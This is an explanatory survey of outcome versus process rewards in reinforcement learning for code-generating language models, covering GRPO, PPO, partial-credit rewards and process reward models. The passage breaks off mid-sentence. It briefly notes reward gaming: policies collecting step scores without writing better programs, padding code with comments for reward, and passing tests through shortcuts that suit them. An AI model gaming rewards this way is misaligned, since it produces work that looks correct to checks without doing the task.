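# Process versus outcome rewards in reinforcement learning for training code-generating language models

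## What are outcome rewards and process rewards, and how does training use them?

In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt, a person or a program scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Language models that write code usually go through this stage late in training, after they have learned from a large body of existing text and code to predict the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol). Reinforcement learning suits code well because a computer can run a program against tests, so no human grader has to read it.

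An outcome reward is a single score for the finished attempt, usually for passing the tests. A process reward is a score for an intermediate step, such as a line of the program, a step of the written reasoning before it, or one turn of a session in which the model works as an agent, editing files and running commands. Outcome rewards are easy to compute and fairly reliable, but they give only one number for the whole program, however long it is. Process rewards are more detailed, but the person or system that scores the steps may make mistakes. Most of the research on combining the two is about whether the extra detail is worth those errors.

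### One training step

In a simple example, the prompt is a request for a function that returns the largest number in a list. The model being trained is called the policy because it acts as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token. It writes several programs by sampling tokens according to those probabilities, so the programs differ. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. An isolated environment runs every program against the problem's unit tests, which are small checks that pair an input with its expected output. Under the usual binary rule, a program receives a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. The optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly, and the next step begins with new problems and the updated policy.

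Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this loop on models of 4 to 7 billion parameters in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. At each step, they drew 64 problems and sampled 16 programs for each, so every update used 1,024 programs. They trained for 768 steps on a set of 3,521 problems, drawing each problem about fourteen times on average.

### The policy gradient

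The update follows an estimate of the policy gradient, the direction in which the parameters should move for the average reward to rise. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give its common form, here in shorter notation:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log p_t$$

Here $\hat g$ is the estimate, $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, and the formula averages over the $N$ tokens sampled for the batch. Token $t$ had probability $p_t$ under the policy, given the prompt and the program so far. (Papers usually write this as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the action $a_t$ is the token and the state $s_t$ is all the text before it.) The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p_t$ is the direction in parameter space that makes this token more likely. The advantage $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better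 the policy did than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, with a stronger effect the larger its magnitude.

The test results affect the gradient only through $\hat A_t$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this is because the log-probability of a whole attempt is a sum of terms, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$. Training therefore doesn't require differentiating through a Python interpreter, and a reward of 0 or 1 is enough.

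Raw rewards in the formula would also give the correct gradient on average, but an estimate from a small number of pass/fail results varies a lot from batch to batch. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the chosen token reduces this variation without changing the expected gradient, because $\nabla_\theta \log p_t$ averages to zero over tokens sampled from the policy. The two algorithms that matter most for code differ mainly in how they obtain this baseline.

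Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues developed on simulated robots and Atari games, trains a value function to estimate each token's advantage. The value function, for language models usually another copy of the model, predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the change in that prediction across the token, plus any reward that arrives there. If a mistake makes the prediction fall from 0.6 to 0.1, the mistake gets an advantage of −0.5. In principle, PPO can therefore locate a mistake in a program even when the only reward comes at the end. In practice this depends on how good the predictions are, and according to the textbook, researchers have not settled how best to train a value function from a language model. The extra copy also takes up a lot of memory.

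Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics, needs no value function. It samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of attempt $i$ gets the same $\hat A_i$.

Suppose four programs earn the rewards (1, 0, 0, 0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the passing program's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each failing program's is −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Software that divides by $G-1$ rather than $G$ when computing the standard deviation gives 1.5 and −0.5.) With rewards (0, 0, 0, 0), every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

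### Clipping and the KL penalty

Trainers often take several gradient steps on one batch of rollouts. After the first of these the policy is no longer the one that wrote the programs, and unchecked updates can become destructively large. PPO, and GRPO after it, tracks the ratio $\rho_t = p_t / p_t^{\text{old}}$ between a token's current probability and its probability at sampling time, and maximises

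$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, clipping removes the gradient for a token with a positive advantage once its probability has risen by 20%, and for a token with a negative advantage once its probability has fallen by 20%. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the full gradient still applies. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit, largely because training without a limit collapsed on one task. Li and colleagues took a single gradient step per batch, which keeps the ratio at 1, so clipping has no effect.

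The KL penalty guards against slower drift. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's token probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model, typically a copy of the policy saved before reinforcement learning. GRPO subtracts this divergence, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$, from its objective; *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04. PPO for language models usually subtracts it from the reward instead. Many recent training runs with checkable answers omit the penalty, as Li and colleagues did.

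### Which line was wrong?

Suppose the policy answers the largest-number problem with this program:

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

Given 3, 8 and 5, the function correctly returns 8, but given −4 and −2 it returns 0. A single test with only negative numbers therefore reduces the binary reward to 0. The only error is in the second line, which should be `best = xs[0]`; the other five lines are correct. Working out which part of an attempt earned or lost the reward is called credit assignment, a problem that GRPO with an outcome reward does not directly solve. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on step-level rewards, points out that every step of a rollout receives the same advantage. Training therefore pushes down the probability of the loop and the return statement as well as the faulty line.

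Comparing programs within a group helps separate faulty lines from correct ones. Suppose three of four programs are the one above and the fourth differs only in its second line, which is correct. The fourth program's advantage is 1.73 and the other three have −0.58 each. These add up to zero, so their effects on the identical first line nearly cancel, while on the second line the update favours `xs[0]` over `0`. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves a general result for pass/fail rewards. A prompt's update equals the average gradient of its passing rollouts minus the average gradient of its failing ones, multiplied by the group's standard deviation. In real groups, programs differ in many places at once, most of them irrelevant to the failure, and it takes many groups for the irrelevant differences to average out. The comparison also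 needs at least one program that passes.

### When every program fails

A group is all-fail if none of its programs passes and all-pass if every one does. The pass/fail reward yields no update in either case. If each program passes independently with probability $p$, a group of $G$ is all-fail with probability $(1-p)^G$ and all-pass with probability $p^G$. For a problem the policy solves 5% of the time, with groups of eight, the all-fail probability is $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$ and the all-pass probability is negligible, so about 66% of groups yield no update. The remaining 34% is the policy's pass@8 on that problem, the chance that at least one of eight sampled programs passes all tests.

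| Pass rate | No update, groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Larger groups increase the average gradient but require more rollouts. Bay and Yearick calculate that at a 5% pass rate, a group of eight rollouts produces on average only about half the gradient that an unlimited group would. Reaching 95% of that gradient takes 69 rollouts, compared with eleven at a 50% pass rate.

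Groups that produce no update are common in practice. Bay and Yearick estimate their share at 44% for groups of eight, based on recorded solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems. *EP-GRPO* (2026) logged a training run on MATH, a set of competition problems, also with groups of eight, and found zero spread in the rewards at 58.77% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports 85% at the worst point of training. These figures combine all-fail and all-pass groups, which call for different remedies. When every attempt passes, the policy has little left to learn from the problem. All-pass groups become more common as the policy improves, which may explain part of the rise in the *EP-GRPO* run. All-fail groups matter more because they come from the problems the policy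 most needs to learn.

When all the programs in a group earn the same reward, a KL penalty, if used, can still update the policy by pulling it back towards the reference model. The reward signal also disappears only in methods that take their baseline from the group. PPO uses a value function instead, which may predict 0.05 for a program that then earns 0. The resulting small negative advantage discourages that output but doesn't give the policy a working program to learn from.

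### What a process reward adds

Accurate step scores would be low for the second of the six lines above and high for the other five, which would solve the credit assignment problem. They could also provide a training signal when all four programs in a group fail, because the programs can have different step scores, so their advantages would not all be zero.

People cannot grade a thousand programs line by line at every update, so the scores usually come from a process reward model (PRM). This is typically a language model trained on examples labelled by people or by an automatic procedure to predict, after each step, whether the step is correct. PPO's value function also produces numbers partway through an attempt, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes the two by what they predict. A value function estimates how much reward the current policy will still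 collect, so it has to keep learning as the policy changes, while a PRM estimates whether the reasoning so far is sound. Training uses the PRM's output as a reward and the value function's output as a baseline. The textbook also describes outcome reward models, which learn to predict whether an answer will turn out correct. Where tests exist, training can use the test result instead.

*DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO for step scores. It normalises each score using the mean and standard deviation of all step scores in the group, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from its step to the end of the attempt. A low score for the second line of the program therefore counts against the first two lines but not the later ones. This method assumes that the PRM's scores are correct, and a policy can also learn to collect high step scores without writing better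 programs.

### Origins in mathematics

The comparison of the two kinds of feedback started with math word problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. The model got 23.5% of answers wrong when trained with feedback on final answers alone, and 22.3% when trained to imitate human-written solutions, which counts as process feedback. The gap in reasoning errors was much wider. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 12.4% contained a wrong step under the best method that trained directly on final answers, compared with 3.8% under a process-based method. These percentages are uncertain because they depend on how the human raters' judgments are counted. The 12.4% rises to 22.8% if only one rater had to spot the mistake, and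 falls to 2.1% if both did.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved to the harder MATH problems, using models built on GPT-4 and 800,000 human labels for individual steps. Labeling stopped at the first mistake, so process labels gave the same information as outcome labels for correct solutions, but also showed where incorrect ones went wrong. Their PRM, used to pick the best of many sampled solutions, solved 78.2% of a 500-problem test set and clearly beat an outcome-trained model. Because the two large models had learned from different data, the team repeated the comparison at small scale with identical solutions, varying only the labels, and process supervision again did better.

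Neither experiment used a policy gradient. Uesato and colleagues used expert iteration, which samples many solutions, keeps the good ones and trains the model to imitate them. Lightman and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. They showed that training a judge on step labels makes it better at evaluating finished solutions, but this does not show that a policy learns more when such a judge supplies its rewards. *DeepSeekMath* did report a gain from using step scores in GRPO, on mathematics with a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

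*Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (2024) added line-level scores from a PRM to reinforcement learning from unit tests, on the grounds that test results alone were too sparse. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than fifty papers. For programs written from a description, it likewise recommends test results as the main reward wherever tests can run, with process rewards only as a supplement.

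## How much can a code model learn from test results alone?

Test results alone can improve a code model a great deal. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with a pass/fail reward, and no scores for intermediate steps, to train Qwen3-8B-Base, which had previously learned only to predict text. The training set held about 24,000 contest problems with verified tests. The share of the model's programs that were correct rose from 25.0% to 37.0% on average across four benchmarks, and from 5.4% to 16.4% on problems from the contest site Codeforces.

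The best argument for training on test results alone is that they measure what the trainers want. A program that passes a thorough set of tests does its job, even if a step grader would have marked down how the model got there. The trainers also don't need a separate grading model, which would take up memory and make mistakes that the policy could learn to exploit.

This argument depends on the quality of the tests. When Zhu and colleagues switched to KodCode, a larger set of machine-written problems and tests, the same model reached 33.5% rather than 37.0%. They explain that machine-written problems lack a trusted solution, which makes it hard to write tests for unusual inputs. A pass/fail reward also yields no update when every program in a group fails, so the policy learns nothing from problems it never solves. Most alternatives try to fix this by giving failed programs different scores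 from one another.

### Four ways to score a finished program

Suppose the faulty `largest` function from the previous section is run on five tests and fails only the one with negative numbers. Four kinds of reward would treat the function as follows.

| Reward | How the computer obtains it | Score for the faulty function |
|---|---|---|
| All tests passed | Runs the tests | 0 |
| Share of tests passed | Runs the tests | 0.8 |
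| Graded errors | Compiles and runs the program, then records how it failed | A middle grade, because it runs but returns a wrong answer |
| Checks without execution | Parses the code, looks for suspicious patterns, compares it with a reference solution or applies a trained reward model | Depends on the check; a pattern checker scores it the same as the corrected function |

Graded error rewards rank the ways a program can fail. Code that doesn't compile might get the lowest grade, code that crashes a higher one, and code that runs but returns a wrong answer the highest of the three. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, cite systems from 2023 and 2024 that used compiler feedback this way. The grades help most while many of the policy's programs still crash or fail to compile. Once nearly all its programs run, nearly all failures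 get the same grade, so when every attempt at a problem fails, the rewards again give the policy little to learn from.

GRPO also exaggerates small differences between grades. If two programs in a group of four crash and the other two run but fail the tests, dividing by the standard deviation gives the crashing programs an advantage of −1 and the other two an advantage of 1, however close the two grades are. The update then reinforces the two failing programs that run as strongly as it would reinforce correct programs in a group where half pass.

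### Does partial credit for tests help?

Several projects had adopted the share of tests passed as a reward before Li and colleagues compared it with pass/fail, changing only the reward within each comparison. They trained two models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B, and one that does not, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained all three with GRPO. They also trained the DeepSeek model with RLOO (reinforce leave-one-out), which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group and does not divide by the standard deviation. They tested the models on 403 problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset.

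| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, pass/fail | Pass@1, partial credit | Pass@16, pass/fail | Pass@16, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Pass@1 was almost equal in three comparisons, and pass/fail scored 2.2 points higher in the fourth. On pass@16, pass/fail was ahead in all four, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. Those gaps are only seven to nine problems out of 403, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single comparison. Policies trained with the two rewards also solved mostly the same problems. In the first row of the table, the two runs agreed on 97% of the training problems.

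Partial credit sped up early training under GRPO, but its lead faded, and under RLOO the early lead was weaker. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation explains the difference. Suppose one of 16 programs passes a tenth of the tests and the rest pass none. GRPO gives that program an advantage of 3.87, the same as for passing every test. RLOO gives it 0.1, compared with 1 for a full pass.

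Li and colleagues also tried two refinements on the first model with GRPO, but neither did better. One gave more weight to harder tests, an idea from Xiaomi's MiMo model. Xiaomi has not published the details, so the researchers made their own version, judging a test's difficulty by how often three models passed it. This reached 40.4% pass@1 and 55.3% pass@16. The other used partial credit for the first 256 updates and pass/fail for the remaining 512. It reached 40.6% pass@1 and 57.8% pass@16, almost identical to using pass/fail throughout.

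### Why partial passes pull in different directions

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that programs tend to pass all the tests or none, which would make partial credit nearly the same as pass/fail. They looked at groups in which the pass rates were not all equal. In 77.5% of these groups there were at least three different pass rates, and 47.2% of the programs in them scored strictly between 0 and 1. Since the reward was dense, they examined the direction in which it moved the policy.

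Researchers took an early checkpoint from a partial-credit run and collected 392 problems on which none of the sampled programs passed. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, supplied a correct solution to each. One small GRPO update based on the failed programs barely changed the probability of the correct solution. When the researchers added a rewritten copy of the correct solution to the group of failed programs, the update made the original solution noticeably more likely under either reward.

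Updating the policy on one program at a time showed that some failed programs moved it towards the correct solution while others in the same group moved it away, so their effects largely cancelled.

In one example, the task is to build a grid in which each cell holds the product of all the other cells, modulo 12345. A brute-force program that divided very large integers passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program was closer to a correct solution but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. Partial credit therefore favored the brute-force approach, which could not work, over one that needed a repair.

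To find out how common this is, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program with the correct one. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the correct solution and a small patch could plausibly fix it. They counted it as harmful if it used a different algorithm, was too slow, or relied on a shortcut that happened to suit the tests. Both kinds appeared in 318 of the 392 problems. In 116 of those 318 (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 225 of all 392 problems (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one.

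The 57.4% figure depends heavily on the judge. It fell to between 21.5% and 41.9% with different instructions or with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The 36.5% figure was more stable, ranging from 28.8% to 37.4%. The probability measurements are also limited because they track one correct solution written by another model, so they could miss progress towards a different correct program. But the training runs support the same conclusion, since partial credit did not lead to more solved problems.

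These results are for Python contest problems and reinforcement learning algorithms that don't use a value function. Li and colleagues also used the same training settings for every reward, so partial credit might do somewhat better with settings tuned for it.

### Rewards that never run the program

Because running tests is slow, Ouyang and colleagues studied whether rewards that are faster to compute could replace it. They used GRPO to train four code models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,438 hard problems. Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder write from left to right, while DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which start with a fully masked answer and fill it in over many passes. For the two left-to-right models, running tests roughly doubled training time compared with simple checks on the text.

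The five rewards were:

- **Format:** whether the answer contains code that a program can extract.
- **Syntax:** whether the code parses.
- **Static checking:** the score from Pylint, a tool that flags undefined names, unused variables and poor style.
- **Similarity:** how closely the code resembles a reference solution in its tokens and structure.
- **Execution:** the share of tests passed. The study had no pass/fail reward.

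The table gives pass@1 in percent on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, followed by LiveCodeBench.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 88.4 / 29.7 | 84.8 / 33.4 | 65.2 / 13.4 | 70.1 / 17.4 |
| Format | 88.4 / 29.8 | 84.1 / 34.1 | 62.2 / 12.6 | 64.0 / 18.2 |
| Syntax | 89.6 / 29.5 | 84.1 / 33.2 | 49.4 / 10.0 | 66.5 / 16.7 |
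| Static checking | 85.4 / 30.0 | 85.4 / 33.7 | 67.7 / 15.5 | 73.8 / 18.9 |
| Similarity | 86.6 / 28.0 | 84.1 / 33.6 | 68.9 / 7.1 | 64.0 / 18.8 |
| Execution | 91.5 / 29.1 | 84.8 / 33.6 | 59.1 / 12.3 | 68.3 / 19.9 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking is a strong alternative to running tests, because it beat execution on most benchmarks for three of the four models. For the left-to-right models, the differences are too small to rank the two methods with much confidence. On HumanEval, Seed-Coder solved one more problem with static checking, and Qwen2.5-Coder solved five more with execution. Every run used the same random seed, so there is no measure of how much the scores vary by chance. In an additional experiment on easier training problems, Qwen2.5-Coder also reached 91.5% on HumanEval with the format reward, which contains no information about whether a program works.

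On LiveCodeBench, no single reward changed the score of either left-to-right model, Qwen2.5-Coder or Seed-Coder, by more than two points, while the pass/fail reward in *CodeScaler* raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score by almost ten. Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder had already learned to follow instructions, and their training set was much smaller than the one in *CodeScaler*, so they may have had little left to learn from any reward.

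The failures were larger. Training DiffuCoder on syntax alone cut its HumanEval score by almost 16 points, and training it on similarity roughly halved its LiveCodeBench score. Its HumanEval score also fell when several rewards were summed, to 47.6% with format plus execution and to 58.5% with all five rewards. Qwen2.5-Coder reached 90.9% with all five, slightly below its score with execution alone.

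Introducing the rewards in stages worked better for DiffuCoder. Training started with the format reward and moved on to syntax, static checking and finally execution, advancing whenever the recent reward for the current stage passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, DiffuCoder reached 64.6% on HumanEval, almost back to its starting score, and 13.8% on LiveCodeBench. Qwen2.5-Coder reached 90.2% and 30.3% on the same benchmarks. This schedule is the closest the study comes to graded errors, since the policy learns to write code that parses before it learns to write code that works.

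A trained reward model can do better than these simple checks. Zhu and colleagues trained one on pairs of programs from an earlier GRPO run, one that passed every test and one that failed at least one. They then used its score in place of the test results. The average over their four benchmarks rose from 37.0% to 38.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 39.1% to 43.4% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Two existing reward models did worse than tests, and the smaller model averaged 29.3% and 33.2% when trained with them.

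This reward model doesn't need to run programs during reinforcement learning, but it learns about correctness only from test results. When Zhu and colleagues built it from KodCode's weaker tests, the policy they trained with it scored 11.6% on Codeforces rather than 16.0%. The method therefore uses good tests to provide rewards for problems that have none. Adding 20,000 such problems brought the smaller model's average to 39.6%.

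They also tried counting programs that passed more than 70% of the tests as good examples. The average score fell from 38.6% to 37.9%, although scores on two of the four benchmarks improved. As in the experiments by Li and colleagues, partial passes did not reliably indicate correctness.

### When outcome learning stalls

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, mathematically analyzed training on problems that a policy almost never solves. In their simplified setting, each prompt has exactly one correct answer, a sequence of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $k$. Training adjusts only a final linear layer, and some setting of that layer separates correct from incorrect tokens by a margin $\gamma$. The outcome reward is 1 only if every token is correct. The process reward indicates without error, after each token, whether the answer so far is correct.

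The cost of learning depends on the base model, the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. Suppose the prompts are in order of the probability that the base model gives to their correct answers. To bring the error rate down to $\varepsilon$, the learner has to succeed on all but the hardest fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. Let $Q(\varepsilon)$ be the base model's probability of a correct answer at that point in the order. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of times the learner has to consult the reward is

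$$\text{outcome: } \frac{\min(1/Q(\varepsilon),\,k^N) + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2} \qquad\qquad \text{process: at most } \frac{Nk + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}$$

If the base model does no better than chance on the hard prompts, $Q(\varepsilon)$ is $k^{-N}$, and the number of attempts needed to learn from outcome rewards grows exponentially with the length of the answer. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no algorithm can do substantially better with outcome rewards in the worst case. With process rewards, the number of attempts grows only in proportion to the length. Similarly, a four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations, but if it clicked at every correct digit, 40 tries would always be enough.

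Another experiment used answers of 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 32. On four of the 32 types of prompt, the base model's chance of a correct answer was below one in a trillion. Training with outcome rewards made no progress on any of the four, while training with process rewards raised the average.

Unlike this setting, programming usually allows many correct solutions, which improves the chance of finding one. Also, nobody has a checker that can determine without error, after every token, whether a program is still on the way to being correct. Real step scores will therefore add less than the theorem shows perfect ones could.

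Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They prove that learning from outcomes is no harder statistically than learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. Their learner starts with a fixed collection of attempts and sees only the total reward for each. It looks for step rewards that add up to those totals, much as someone could work out the price of each item in a shop from enough receipts that showed only totals. With high probability, the error in predicting a policy's average reward is at most about

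$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log|\mathcal{R}|}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of attempts and $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions. The coverage coefficient $C$ measures how well the data represents the policy in question. It is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often that policy takes the action in that state to how often the data-collecting policy did. Researchers had generally assumed that outcome learning depends on the same ratio computed over whole attempts, which can be exponentially larger.

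That improvement depends on different attempts passing through the same states. Many routes through a maze lead to the same square, so data can cover every square without covering every route. But when a language model writes, the state is all the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for a model choosing tokens, step-level coverage essentially reduces to coverage of whole attempts.

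The two results are compatible. Suppose the base model collected the data and writes the only correct answer with probability $\alpha$. For an ideal policy that always writes that answer, $C$ is $1/\alpha$, and the number of tries needed with outcome rewards in the other paper grows with the same quantity. When $\alpha$ is tiny, the bound from Jia and colleagues still holds but is too loose to be useful. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call their barrier computational rather than statistical because it concerns how many tries a learner needs to find good attempts, whereas Jia and colleagues assume that the data already covers them. For code, both results suggest that outcome rewards work on problems the policy sometimes solves, and that step scores could help most on problems it almost never solves.

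Jia and colleagues also prove that maximising the sum of the step scores maximises the expected final reward if each score is the step's advantage, meaning how much the step changes the expected final reward when some fixed policy finishes the attempt. This is because the advantages summed over an attempt equal, on average, the trained policy's expected reward minus a constant. Scoring each step by the expected final reward after it, without subtracting the expected reward before it, can lead to a worse policy.

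### A process reward hidden in GRPO

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, argue that GRPO with an outcome reward already scores steps. In the group of four `largest` programs from the previous section, the advantages cancel on the opening that all four share. The result is the same as if GRPO had scored the opening by the average reward of the programs that contain it (0.25) minus the group average (also 0.25). The programs split at the starting value of `best`. From there on, the three failing programs have an average reward of 0 and keep their advantage of −0.58, while the passing one keeps its advantage of 1.73.

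Sullivan and Koller prove that GRPO's objective is identical to one that scores each opening shared by several rollouts according to those rollouts' average outcome. The proof assumes one gradient step per batch and a loss that weights every token equally, both of which are common in practice.

This view of GRPO also revealed a possible flaw. If three of six rollouts pass, but only one of the three that share an opening does, that opening's average reward is 0.33, below the group's average of 0.5. The update then discourages the opening even though it led to a correct program. Sullivan and Koller propose a variant, λ-GRPO, which adds a normalising factor to correct for how many rollouts share a step. They report better results on reasoning benchmarks and about twice the training speed.

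The hidden scores are much cruder than those of an accurate PRM. They depend on rollouts that begin with exactly the same tokens. In the `largest` example, the loop is correct and identical in all four programs, but it comes after the split, so in the failing programs it gets the same −0.58 as the faulty value. Sullivan and Koller found that rollouts often shared openings when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Programs that follow long passages of reasoning may diverge much earlier, and any token that no other rollout shares gets only the outcome score. An opening that only two rollouts share gets a score based on just two test results.

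The theorem shows that two ways of writing the update are equal, so the hidden scores contain no information beyond the test results. When every program in a group fails, the average reward is zero for each opening and for the whole group, so the update is still zero.

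## How are the individual steps of a program scored?

Tests score only finished programs, so scores for individual steps must come from something else. Researchers have had the policy complete partial programs, altered single lines of correct programs, compared better and worse reasoning, used the token probabilities of a second language model, and used a general-purpose model to evaluate each step. The resulting scores measure different things and are wrong in different ways.

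### Finishing a partial program

Tests can't be run on an unfinished program, but the policy can complete the program so that it can be tested. Ning Dai and colleagues at ByteDance use this method in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, where a step is one line. They sample up to 20 completions from the policy for each prefix (the opening lines of a program). They label the prefix +1 if any completed program passes every test and −1 if all 20 fail.

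To generate fewer endings, they find the first bad line by binary search. In their five-line example, the policy first tries to finish the program given the first three lines. One of its endings passes, so lines 1 to 3 get +1 and the search moves on to lines 4 and 5. Given the first four lines, the policy fails in all 20 attempts, so lines 4 and 5 both get −1. This example takes two checks, and a 40-line program needs at most six.

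A prefix can be correct even if every attempt to finish it fails. Suppose the rest of the problem is so hard that the policy completes a correct prefix successfully only 5% of the time. All 20 endings then fail with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, and the prefix is mislabeled as containing a mistake. This probability rises to 82% if the success rate is 1%, and falls to about 1% if the success rate is 20%. The labels are therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where step scores could help most.

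A label of +1 doesn't prove that every line is right, either. In the faulty `largest` function, the policy could follow `best = 0` with `best = xs[0]`, which repairs the mistake, or write the whole faulty loop and then end with `return max(xs)`. An unlimited search for endings would accept the first five lines and reject only `return best`, which is correct in itself. With 20 endings, the first rejection would probably come earlier, because a policy rarely corrects or ignores what it has just written. The position of that rejection therefore depends on which endings the policy tends to write, as well as on the program.

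This makes the score much like a value function's output, and Dai and colleagues also use their PRM as the starting point for PPO's value function. Unlike an advantage, the label describes the whole prefix rather than what the newest line changed. In their example, line 5 gets −1 because of line 4, regardless of what line 5 contains. The theorem of Jia and colleagues in the previous section implies that a better score would be the change in expected reward, which would put the whole penalty on line 4.

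Sampling endings for every program during reinforcement learning would be far too slow, so Dai and colleagues trained a PRM beforehand to predict the labels. They collected the labels from four stages of an earlier training run and trained the PRM to minimize squared error. With this loss, a prediction of 0.2 corresponds to a 60% chance that the label is +1. They labeled comments 0 because the policy could otherwise collect reward by writing them.

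Training a PRM on fewer labels sometimes worked better. ByteDance's Doubao-Lite model reached 29.8% pass@1 on LiveCodeBench after reinforcement learning with a PRM trained only on failed programs that had a correctable prefix, meaning one the policy could complete into a passing program. With a PRM trained on all the data, the model reached 26.9%, below the 28.2% it reached with test results alone. A plausible reason is that every line has the same label in programs that pass and in failed programs without a correctable prefix, so a PRM can fit those labels by recognising easy and hard problems. The label changes partway through only in failed programs with a correctable prefix.

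### Changing one line of a correct program

*Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2025) starts from a reference solution that already works and labels every prefix of it positive. A second language model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, then rewrites one line at a time. It either mutates the line, which should change what the line does, or refactors it, which should not. The new line is labeled positive if it passes all the tests when combined with the rest of the reference solution, and negative otherwise. The process reward model's training examples leave out everything after the rewritten line.

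A mutation might change `best = xs[0]` to `best = 0`. The program then fails, and the faulty line gets the negative label because nothing else has changed. This is more precise than sampling endings for partial programs, and it takes less computation because one run of the tests replaces up to 20 sampled endings. However, the method needs a reference solution for every problem.

Some negative labels will be wrong because they depend on the rest of that particular solution. The line `top = xs[0]` is a good way to begin, but the reference loop still refers to `best`, so the program crashes. Weak tests cause the opposite error. In MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three tests each, Ye and colleagues found that some faulty lines passed all three. They had language models write more tests before producing the final training set of 3,469 positive and 2,674 negative labels.

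An editor also introduced the mistakes in this data by changing correct code one line at a time. Single-line edits are unlikely to reproduce the failures of a policy that chooses the wrong algorithm.

### Comparing better and worse reasoning

A policy that reasons before it writes code can go wrong before the first line. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, therefore score the reasoning. They had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct write out its reasoning for a problem, then produce improved versions and versions with subtle flaws, such as a factual error or a missing logical step. Each training example pairs a better version $a$ with a worse version $b$, and the reward model learns scores $s$ that minimise

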